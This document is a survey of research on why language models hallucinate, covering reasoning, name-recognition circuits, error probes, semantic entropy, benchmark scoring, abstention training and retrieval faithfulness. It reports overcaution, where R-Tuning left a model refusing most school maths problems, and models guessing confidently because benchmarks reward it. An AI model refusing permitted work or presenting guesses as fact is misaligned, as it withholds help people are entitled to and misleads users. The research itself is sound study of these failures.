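Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation. A model performs a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so it does more before answering when the text is longer. To isolate this effect, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. One copy of the sentence helped less than many copies, so switching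 to reasoning mode cannot explain the whole gain. On SimpleQA Verified, performance improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined. Filler never helped as much as real reasoning.

The content of the reasoning also helps, because related facts act as cues. When asked for the 10th King of Nepal without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then switched reasoning off and gave the model its own list of facts, without the statement that Birendra was the tenth king. It still answered correctly, but when given meaningless filler of the same length, it named the seventh king.

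They repeated this for the other questions, removing any statement that disclosed the answer. These short lists of facts recovered most of the benefit of reasoning, even with reasoning switched off. This fits the idea that a model can hold a fact too weakly to recall it from a short question but strongly enough to recall it with a few more cues.

However, the model generates these cues itself, and they may be false. The researchers checked each fact in the reasoning with a version of Gemini that could search the web. They compared attempts whose facts were all correct with those containing at least one false fact.

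| Question set | Right answers when all recalled facts were correct | Right answers when at least one was false |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Some of this difference arises because hard questions lead to both false facts in the reasoning and wrong answers. Among attempts at the same question, those with a false fact in the reasoning were still right less often, but the effect looked smaller. Even this does not prove that the false facts cause the wrong answers, since a poor attempt at recall could produce both.

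Keeping only the attempts with correct facts would have raised accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. This has limited practical use, because a system that can search the web to check the reasoning could usually search for the answer instead.

### Do reasoning models hallucinate more or less?

Better recall does not necessarily reduce hallucinations. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions and gets 40 right, gets 20 wrong, and abstains on the other 40. When it reasons before answering, it answers all 100 and gets 60 right. Its accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, but its wrong answers double from 20 to 40.

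Neither study settles which effect is larger. Gekhman and colleagues' main measure counts a question as a success if at least one of 100 answers is right. WikiProfile's grading ignores abstentions, so a model that declines seven times and answers correctly once gets full marks. Calderon and colleagues describe the wider evidence as contested, with some studies reporting that reasoning improves accuracy and others that it increases hallucination.

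The type of training may explain part of the disagreement. In WikiProfile, models trained to reason gave correct answers more consistently when they reasoned. The researchers also prompted three of the Gemma 3 models, which had no such training, to write out their thoughts. These models became more likely to get at least one of eight answers right but less likely to get nearly all of them right. Such a change can make the model worse for a user who asks only once. The researchers caution that the model families also differed in size, data and other training.

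The AA-Omniscience results are also mixed. They change little across Claude Fable 5.2's highest effort settings, but Gemini 4 Carbon's reported hallucination rate is higher at high effort than at medium.

### Recognising a name

A model that can't recall a fact should ideally abstain. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is on by default and pushes the model to say it has too little information to answer. When a question concerns a familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, other internal activity suppresses the circuit and the model answers. The circuit stays on for an unfamiliar name, such as "Michael Batkin", and the model declines.

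To test this account, the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" signal while asking about Batkin. The model then consistently answered that he played chess. The same error can occur without intervention if a name is familiar to the model but the model has no other information about the person. The familiar name turns off the refusal, and the model produces a plausible answer instead. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts.

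Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had found similar signals in the smaller, freely downloadable models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, which they reported in *Do I Know This Entity?*. As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a hidden state into a small number of active "features" out of thousands. They looked for features that responded differently to known and unknown players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

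One feature in Gemma 2 2B responded to familiar names such as "Michael Jordan", and another responded to unfamiliar ones such as "Michael Joordan" and Wilson Brown, an invented player. When the researchers amplified the unfamiliar-name feature, the chat version of the model refused almost every question, including one about a well-known player. When they amplified the familiar-name feature, the chat model made up an answer about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

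The features also influenced recall. In these models, some attention components move facts from the position of a name to the position where the model writes its answer. Amplifying the unknown-name feature made these components attend less to the name, even when the model had stored facts about it. A false signal that a name is unfamiliar could therefore prevent the model from retrieving a stored fact.

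These signals do not indicate whether the stored fact is true. The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* reports that Gemma 2 2B associated the Eiffel Tower with Dubai when prompted in Arabic, and that manipulating the name-recognition features still worked.

### Predicting errors from internal activity

If hidden states contain signs of poor recall, software might use those signs to warn the user. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states and estimates the chance that an answer is wrong. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

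Researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Ferrando and colleagues found a single feature in a small chat model that predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. The feature also responded to ordinary text about undisclosed facts, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation.

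Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes that can flag a suspect name, date or citation while the model is still writing. For training examples, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each of these details in long answers and label it as supported or unsupported. On Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, and adding LoRA adapters raised this to 0.90. Probes trained on one model's answers also worked on other models' answers.

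A human checker agreed with the labels in 42 of 50 cases. When the researchers planted errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling system caught 81% of the errors but wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 details were false, it would flag 81 false details and about 140 true ones. The researchers also counted a detail as hallucinated when the search found too little evidence to decide, so their probes may partly learn to flag obscure details.

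*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) identified a more basic limitation. A model with no information about Brenda Johnston may give Portland as her birthplace. The same model may give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because his name often appears near the city's. That strong association also produces the right answer when the question is where he studied.

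They separated these errors by preventing the model from using the subject's name and measuring how much its predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classified the error as one of association. In Llama 3 8B, detectors achieved AUROCs of 0.86–0.93 for the errors without a strong association but only 0.48–0.69 for the errors of association, where 0.5 is chance. The hidden states showed whether the model was recalling something about the subject but were a poor guide to whether the answer was true.

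Errors of association are most common for familiar subjects. For the most popular subjects in the test, 52% of answers were correct, 14% were errors of association and 34% were other errors. For the least popular, 1% were errors of association and 94% were other errors. Detectors are therefore better at catching inventions about obscure people than confusions about famous ones. Such confusions may be common in everyday use, and a bigger memory for individual facts might not prevent them if the association overrides the correct fact.

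Researchers disagree about how complex a probe should be. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (December 2025) argues that simple linear probes miss patterns in the deeper layers, and reports better results with small neural networks. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, tested three models with about 7 billion weights on controlled pairs of examples. They found that most of the signal lay along a single direction in the hidden states, and that removing this direction reduced detection to chance. A simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.952 and matched or beat 12 more complex designs. They limit their conclusions to this controlled setting.

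A probe's high score can also mislead, because the probe may be detecting only superficial properties that the errors share. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), which concerns mistakes in reasoning, notes that the length and form of an answer and the difficulty of the problem all help predict whether the answer is correct.

Other researchers are trying to predict errors earlier or explain them better. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) describes a probe that estimates, before the model writes anything, what share of its possible answers would be wrong. A chatbot could use this estimate to decide whether to search the web before answering. *HalluSAE* (2026) links particular features to kinds of error, such as confusing two entities or shifting a number.

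### Comparing several answers

Probes need access to a model's hidden states, which companies usually keep private. Semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning, requires only the answers. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the method to Farquhar and colleagues, whose 2024 work showed that it could detect some hallucinations.

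*OpenHalDet* (2026) sets out the procedure. The software samples several answers and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if a language model trained to judge implication finds that each implies the other. If *p*<sub>*c*</sub> is the share of answers in group *c*, or their share of the total probability where the model reveals it, the semantic entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>*c*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>*c*</sub>.

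Suppose a model answers the question about Oasis's first gig ten times:

| Meaning of the answer | Number of answers |
|---|---|
| The Boardwalk (in any wording) | 6 |
| The Haçienda | 2 |
| The Roadhouse | 1 |
| King Tut's | 1 |

"The Boardwalk" and "They played at the Boardwalk club" count as one meaning. The entropy is

−(0.6 log<sub>2</sub> 0.6 + 0.2 log<sub>2</sub> 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 log<sub>2</sub> 0.1) ≈ 1.57 bits.

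The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 3.32 bits if all ten differed. A developer chooses a threshold above which the system warns the user or declines to answer.

Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that a model repeats consistently. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B gave exactly the same answer ten times for about 12% of its hallucinations on one set of questions. It proposes training models to vary their answers more when they are uncertain.

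More often, the wording changes but the false meaning stays the same. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tested seven datasets and found that, depending on the dataset, 39% to 99% of hallucinated queries had sampled answers that all meant the same thing, so their semantic entropy was zero.

Sampling also multiplies the computation needed for every answer. Obeso and colleagues adapted semantic entropy to long answers and got an AUROC of 0.71 on Llama 3.3 70B, well below that of their probes. Other researchers have trained probes to estimate semantic entropy from a single pass, which takes less computation but is less accurate.

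A model's token probabilities can reveal some of the errors that semantic entropy misses. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, when all the answers to a question agreed, these probabilities showed more uncertainty for hallucinations than for correct answers on six of the seven datasets. But depending on the dataset, 21–56% of those hallucinations showed less uncertainty than the typical correct answer.

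## Why do models guess, and can they be trained to say they do not know?

A language model that lacks a fact, or can't recall it, could reply "I don't know". Most tests score that reply the same as a wrong answer, so developers who choose models by their test scores tend to choose ones that guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why hallucinations persist after post-training. Other researchers have trained small models to abstain. Those models give far fewer wrong answers than before, but they still guess too often about obscure facts.

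### When guessing pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and subtracts *L* points for a wrong answer. If a model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*).

This is better than abstaining only if

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*).

The table applies the rule to a model that is 60% sure of its answer.

| Penalty *L* | Confidence needed | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
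|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | 0.6 | answer |
| 1 | above 50% | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | answer |
| 3 | above 75% | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | abstain |

Ordinary right-or-wrong scoring gives a wrong answer the same zero as an abstention, so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that guessed the birthdays of 3,650 strangers would get about ten right and 3,640 wrong, and would still outscore a model that answered "I don't know" every time.

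An examiner can create the same incentive by giving partial credit for abstaining. Giving 0.75 points for abstaining, with no penalty for wrong answers, is equivalent to a penalty of 3, because under both schemes answering scores better on average only when the chance of being right is above 75%. With the partial credit, a model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.6 points by answering and get 0.75 by abstaining.

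Kalai and colleagues show how much the scoring rule can matter by comparing two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. Accuracy alone favours o4-mini, but any penalty above about 0.08 points per wrong answer puts GPT-5-mini ahead. When the researchers told both models to always make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower because it abstained, not because it knew less. Guessing served its users badly, since it added about 6 right answers and 56 wrong ones per 100 questions.

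### What popular benchmarks reward

In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards, covering subjects such as science, mathematics and programming. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". In the exception, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help the user gets 3 or 4 points and a fair reply with some hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so WildBench too may favour guessing.

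Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, also reports how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that this match does not measure hallucination, because a model that answered every question wrongly but stated 0% confidence in each answer would be perfectly calibrated.

The survey shows how these tests treat abstention, but not how strongly the tests influence training. Kalai and colleagues say that developers effectively optimise for benchmark scores when they choose data and methods. Three of the four have worked at OpenAI and are probably in a position to know, but they do not measure the effect. Their explanation also shifts some of the blame from developers to the tests.

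They don't think adding more hallucination tests will help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing. They propose instead that existing benchmarks give the model the rules for scoring errors and abstentions, which they call an "open rubric". A model could then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, as students do in exams.

### Telling models the penalty

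In February 2026, researchers tested a simple consistency check on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model answered every question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system returned the first answer, and otherwise it replied "I don't know". The researchers compared these responses with each model's ordinary answers.

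The next table shows the results when the questions did not mention scoring. The wrong-answer rates are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a percentage point.

| Model | Right, without → with check | Wrong, without → with check | Score at *L* = 1, without → with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 5 → 28 |
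| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 7 → 14 |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it also removed some of every model's right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question. With a penalty of 1, this alone raised GPT-5's score from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22, with smaller gains for the other two. The consistency check raised all four scores further.

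With no penalty for errors, abstaining is pointless, so the researchers had each model choose the better of its two answers. This improved accuracy by one or two points. They conclude that open rubrics reward developers for adopting the check at every penalty, including zero, but the gain at zero came from choosing between answers, not from abstaining. An unstated penalty of 1 would also have favoured the check, as the table shows. The main advantage of stating the rule is that it shows whether a model can adjust its behaviour to the penalty.

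The four models generally abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all of them scored below zero without the check, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right, even though the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. At a penalty of 9, fewer than 90% were right. Faults in SimpleQA's answer key affect only about 3% of the questions, too few to explain the result at a penalty of 3.

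The experiment shows that the scoring rule can determine whether a method for reducing hallucinations looks like an improvement. It does not show that open rubrics would lead to better models, because nobody retrained the models using the new scores. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot a question. A model that abstains well when told the penalty for a wrong answer may still guess when a user asks for a date without mentioning one.

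### How post-training can encourage guessing

In supervised fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, developers give a model example questions and train it to reproduce the answers. If the model does not already know an answer, the example may teach it to guess. Gekhman and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) by varying the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned the new facts much more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned them, it hallucinated more on other questions, roughly in proportion to the number of new facts learned.

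*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two explanations from other studies for why models hallucinate after learning new facts. One is that a model faced with an unfamiliar question imitates the answers it learned to give to such questions during fine-tuning. The other is that newly learned names become more probable even in unrelated contexts. If the first explanation is right, developers could reduce the problem by pairing unfamiliar questions in the fine-tuning data with "I don't know" instead of the answer.

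Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces replies and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores are often based on human preferences. If people prefer a confident answer to an admission of doubt, this too would encourage guessing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which well-calibrated models became overconfident after reinforcement learning. Rewarding correctness alone can have the same effect, so these findings do not show that human preferences are responsible.

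### Rewarding abstention

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, changed the reward to 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Their method samples several replies to each question and compares each reply's reward with the group's average. If the model never gets a question right, an abstention scores above average and becomes more likely. If some replies are right, they score higher still, so the model is less likely to learn to abstain on questions it can answer. When the researchers gave abstentions −1 as well, abstentions scored the same as wrong answers, and the model soon stopped abstaining.

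They trained Llama 3.1 8B on one set of factual questions and tested it on that set and three others. The table gives the average results when the model had no documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on right answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstention scored as wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
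| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

TruthRL eliminated more than half of the original model's wrong answers and lost about one right answer per 100 questions. Compared with reinforcement learning for accuracy alone, it produced 5.7 fewer right answers and 42.8 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. It is the better of the two methods if a wrong answer does more than about 13% as much harm as a right answer does good.

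The effect on right answers varied between models. Under TruthRL, Qwen2.5 7B's right answers fell from 23% to 19%, while its wrong answers fell from 61% to 13%. When the researchers supplied retrieved documents, Llama's right answers rose from 38% to 44%, while Qwen's fell by one percentage point.

R-Tuning, the older method in the table, fine-tunes the model to reply "I don't know" to questions it cannot answer. The researchers identified these questions by sampling 256 answers to each one and checking whether any was right. The method generalized poorly to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original Llama model solved 83.0% of them, but after R-Tuning it solved 2.4% and abstained on 91.3%. When trained with TruthRL instead, it solved 84.6% and abstained on 2.7%. A model can therefore learn to refuse too broadly, and counting only wrong answers would not reveal this.

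Changing the reward for abstaining shifts the balance between answering and abstaining. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and abstaining *a*, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + *a*)/2. The researchers tried three values of *a* on the original question set, with documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
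| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Moving from the first reward to the second removed 7.5 wrong answers per 100 questions and lost about one right answer. The next step removed only 3.6 more wrong answers and lost six more right ones. A developer has to choose this trade-off before training, although users of the same model may need different trade-offs.

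### Stating confidence

One way around this is to have the model answer every question and state how confident it is, leaving the user to decide which answers to trust. Damani and colleagues trained a model to do this with a method called RLCR. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the model's stated confidence, the reward is

*y* − (*q* − *y*)².

The first term rewards a right answer, and the second penalises the gap between the stated confidence and the result. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if it states 60% confidence, but only 0.20 if it states 100%. The expected reward is highest, at *p*², when the model states its true probability *p* of being right. Because *p*² grows with *p*, the reward also favours choosing the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated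 but earn nothing.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They sometimes removed the relevant paragraphs, so the model could not always find the answer. They then measured its calibration error, the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other sets | Calibration error on six other sets |
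|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

Rewarding only correctness made calibration worse on the other question sets, though not on HotpotQA. RLCR improved calibration on both, with almost no loss of accuracy, but a gap of 21 points is still large. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, the model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true.

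### Training for a stated target

Another approach trains a single model to meet whatever accuracy target the user sets, which is close to the open rubric that Kalai and colleagues proposed. A target of 75% corresponds to a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer. An earlier attempt varied the target and penalty during training, but the finished model behaved almost identically at every target.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced this failure to a routine step in the training method. The method takes each reply's reward, subtracts the average for its group of sampled replies, and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards vary. Suppose half of the replies in a group are right and half are wrong. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are 1 and −1, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.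 With a penalty of 9, they are 1 and −9, with an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 5. Both cases give training signals of +1 and −1, so the larger penalty has no effect. The size of the penalty affects training only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

He and colleagues left out the division and limited the size of the rewards at high targets to keep training stable. They tested their method, RLEC, on a model with 4 billion weights. Across eight benchmarks, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased abstentions from about 19% to 49%. The accuracy of the remaining answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

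RLEC did worst on obscure facts. He and colleagues scored each model so that never answering earned zero, and averaged the scores over targets from 0% to 90%. With RLEC, their larger model, which has 30 billion weights, scored −0.015 on AA-Omniscience and −0.132 on SimpleQA Verified. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it scored −0.198 and −0.309. RLEC therefore helped considerably, but the model would still have done better on these tests by never answering.

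They explain that errors on such tests often come from missing facts, which confidence control can do less to fix. Missing facts explain why the model gave few right answers, but not why it answered so many questions it should have declined. Part of the reason may be that the training questions, which came from mathematics and HotpotQA, gave the model little practice in recognising obscure facts it did not know. Guo and Li showed that recognising such facts also takes memory.

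These training experiments used models with 4 to 30 billion weights, which are probably far smaller than the leading chatbots. They show that suitable rewards can teach a model to abstain, but not how many right answers a leading model would lose from the same training.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argued in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no training method can eliminate hallucinations. They treat a language model as a computable function, which is a procedure a computer can carry out to produce one output for each input. A second computable function defines the correct outputs, and the model hallucinates if its output differs from the correct one for any input.

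Their proof uses the diagonal argument that Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models, including every stage of their training, and list all the questions. Then define the truth so that the first model is wrong on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on. With three models and two possible answers, the list might begin like this:

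| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **red** | blue | red |
| Model 2 | red | **red** | blue |
| Model 3 | blue | blue | **blue** |
| Truth, by definition | blue | blue | red |

Each model in the list is wrong on at least one question, the one that shares its number. To make each model wrong infinitely often, Xu and colleagues define the correct answer to question *n* so that it differs from every answer the first *n* models give. Model 5 is then wrong on question 5 and every question after it.

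The theorem shows that every computable model, however much training data it receives, fails to match some possible truth, so no training method can produce a model that would be perfect whatever the truth happened to be. A model could still be right about the actual world, because actual facts, such as the dates of battles, were not chosen to contradict a list of language models, and the theorem gives no error rate.

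Xu and colleagues conclude that real models must hallucinate because the paper's formal world is part of the real one. This follows only if models cannot correctly answer some real questions. The paper gives examples, such as deciding whether one statement in first-order logic follows from another, which no program can do correctly in every case. A model that had to answer every such question would make mistakes, but most people looking up facts do not ask such questions.

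Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, mainly because a model can decline to answer. They add that declining may be easier for a small model than for a larger one. A model with no ability in Māori can decline every question in Māori, while a model with some ability has to distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't.

Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. But they argue that once a model answers even one question outside its training data, that answer would be wrong under some possible truth. The model therefore can't be guaranteed to be right under every possible truth, but this does not show that its answer is wrong in the actual world. They also say that their theorem for all computable models does not apply to systems that get information from an outside source, such as a database, in addition to training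 examples.

### Infinitely many errors can be rare

A model can make infinitely many errors and still be wrong very rarely. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with randomly drawn whole numbers, where each number is half as likely to come up as the one before it. There are infinitely many numbers from 20 upwards, but together they come up only about once in a million draws. Similarly, a model might be wrong about infinitely many questions that users almost never ask.

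Some training method can provably make the probability of hallucination as small as one likes, whatever the truth is and whichever questions users tend to ask. For this to work, the training questions must come from the same distribution as the users' questions, every training answer must be acceptable, and there must be enough examples. To know in advance how many examples are enough, the developer also needs some information about how long the questions are likely to be.

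The method in the proof memorises questions and answers, and returns a blank for any question it has not memorised. Most questions people ask are short, and there are only finitely many short strings of characters, so with enough examples the method will cover almost every question users are likely to ask.

The number of examples can be enormous. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10<sup>28</sup> possible strings of 20 characters, though most are gibberish. Suzuki and colleagues do not recommend the method, and they show that, without further assumptions about language, no method can do much better in the worst case. Their theorem shows only that the diagonal argument cannot explain why real models hallucinate as often as they do. The theorem is compatible with Kalai and Vempala's result, which concerns training data that omits many facts.

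The proof counts a blank as a hallucination unless it is an acceptable answer. If a blank means "I don't know", the memorising method never gives a false answer, even with little data, but it leaves most questions unanswered.

### Breadth and validity

Another group of theorems concerns models that must produce a wide range of valid text. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan considered a learner that sees valid strings one at a time and must produce new ones, knowing only that the set of valid strings belongs to some family of infinite sets. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) recounts their result that if the family's members can be listed one after another, some method eventually produces only valid strings. A learner can therefore stop making errors, but it may then produce only a small part of what is valid.

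Kalavasis and colleagues studied this tension in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024). A simple example shows how it arises. Suppose the valid numbers are either all the integers or only those from some unknown lowest number upwards. An opponent shows the learner valid numbers in any order, but must eventually show all of them. The learner can avoid errors by always naming a number larger than any it has seen.

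If breadth is also required, the learner must eventually be able to produce every valid number and no invalid one. The opponent shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner's range is exactly the numbers from 0 upwards. The learner must reach this range, because those may be all the valid numbers. The opponent then shows −1 and continues until the range starts at −1, then does the same with −2, and so on forever. Over this process, the opponent shows every integer, so all integers are valid, but the learner keeps returning to a range that is too small. A learner that instead assumed all integers were valid would produce invalid numbers whenever there was a lowest valid number.

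For families like this one, a learner that sees only valid examples can guarantee either full breadth or eventual freedom from errors, but not both. The result does not rule out a chatbot that answers some questions correctly and declines the rest, because abstaining gives up breadth. It also does not predict how often a broad model will be wrong.

Later work shows that the trade-off between breadth and hallucination is not always direct. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) finds that when some strings matter more than others, a learner can achieve useful breadth while keeping its hallucination rate low, though not zero. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) describes a case in which no amount of additional hallucination increases breadth, so making a model more willing to guess does not always make it cover more of the truth.

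The type of feedback also matters. In the integer example, suppose the opponent must eventually show the invalid numbers too, labelled as invalid. The learner can then assume all integers are valid until it sees an invalid one, and afterwards start its range just above the highest invalid number it has seen. Its range will eventually be exactly right. Pretraining provides no such labels, but post-training provides some whenever it penalises a wrong answer.

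## Why do models misreport documents they have been given?

A document can supply facts that a model lacks, and it usually makes the model's answers more accurate. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* tested a model on 213 prescriptions with and without information from the drugs' package inserts. Without the inserts, the model made a false comment on 42 prescriptions (19.7%), such as a wrong dose or an invented drug interaction. With them, the number fell to 10 (4.7%). Eight of the remaining errors concerned interactions, mostly in prescriptions that combined more than two drugs. The researchers suspect that the model still goes beyond the supplied text when information about several drugs overlaps.

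### From question to answer

Suppose a tenant asks a housing association's chatbot how much notice they have to give before moving out. The association's tenancy handbook requires six weeks, but most leases in the model's training text require one month.

RAG software splits the association's documents into short passages and indexes them in advance. When someone asks a question, it searches the index for similar passages. A keyword search counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. It could miss the six-week rule if the handbook calls moving out "termination of tenancy". A vector search uses a separate neural network to turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers, and looks for the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. It might rank a passage about hiring a removal van above the rule. Either search could return the 2019 handbook, which required four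 weeks, if nobody had deleted it.

The software next keeps only the few highest-ranked results, because the model's input has a maximum length and longer inputs cost more. If it keeps three passages and the six-week rule ranks fourth, the model never receives the rule. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an early tool at UC San Diego Health that used GPT-4 to summarise patients' charts. The tool drew on only three kinds of notes, and the notes and summary together had to fit into 8,192 tokens. GPT-4 could not report a finding that appeared only in another kind of note, however well it summarised.

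The model then reads the selected passages together with the question. It may connect a number with the wrong subject and give the two weeks' notice that the handbook requires for garages. Finally, as it writes the answer token by token, it may write "one month", as in most leases, or correctly write "six weeks" but add that the tenant must send the notice by registered post, which the handbook does not require.

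If each of the four steps succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, only 81% of answers would be right. A better model will not fix an error if the six-week rule never reached the model's input. A developer can trace the error by checking whether the rule was in the index, then in the search results, then in the input.

### When the document contradicts the training text

If the rule did reach the input and the model still answers "one month", its parametric knowledge has probably overridden the document. Ordinary documents are poor tests of this because they usually agree with the training text, so a correct answer could come from either. Researchers therefore change a fact in the document. If the model answers with the changed fact, it almost certainly took it from the document.

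Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, automated the procedure. Their software finds the name, date or number in a passage that answers a question, picks a random replacement of the same type from a bank of 76,953 entries, and substitutes it throughout the passage. In one altered passage, the Virgin Mary appears at Lourdes in 1858 to "Kiyomori" instead of Bernadette Soubirous, and the answer key changes to match. The software produced 99,094 examples from 174,640 questions.

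Some of the altered passages are implausible. In one, the actor David Soul was born in "Amritsar, Illinois". A model that rejects this is arguably behaving sensibly, but the test would mark it as unfaithful. In another example, the answer key gives Sri Lanka as the country that uses the rufiyaa, but the printed passage still names the Maldives, so a faithful model would be marked wrong. An automated check of 200 examples found no leftover names, but it covered only one of the two source datasets, and the Maldives example came from the other.

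When a document conflicts with a model's parametric knowledge, the model may follow either one. *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites some studies in which models kept to their parametric knowledge and others in which they followed a coherent document. ClashEval (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) helps explain the difference. It tested six models, including GPT-4o, on passages with errors that ranged from subtle to blatant. The models abandoned a correct answer for the passage's wrong one more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the error was blatant, and more often when they had assigned their original answer a low probability. A model would therefore accept an incorrect notice period of nine weeks more readily than one of nine years.

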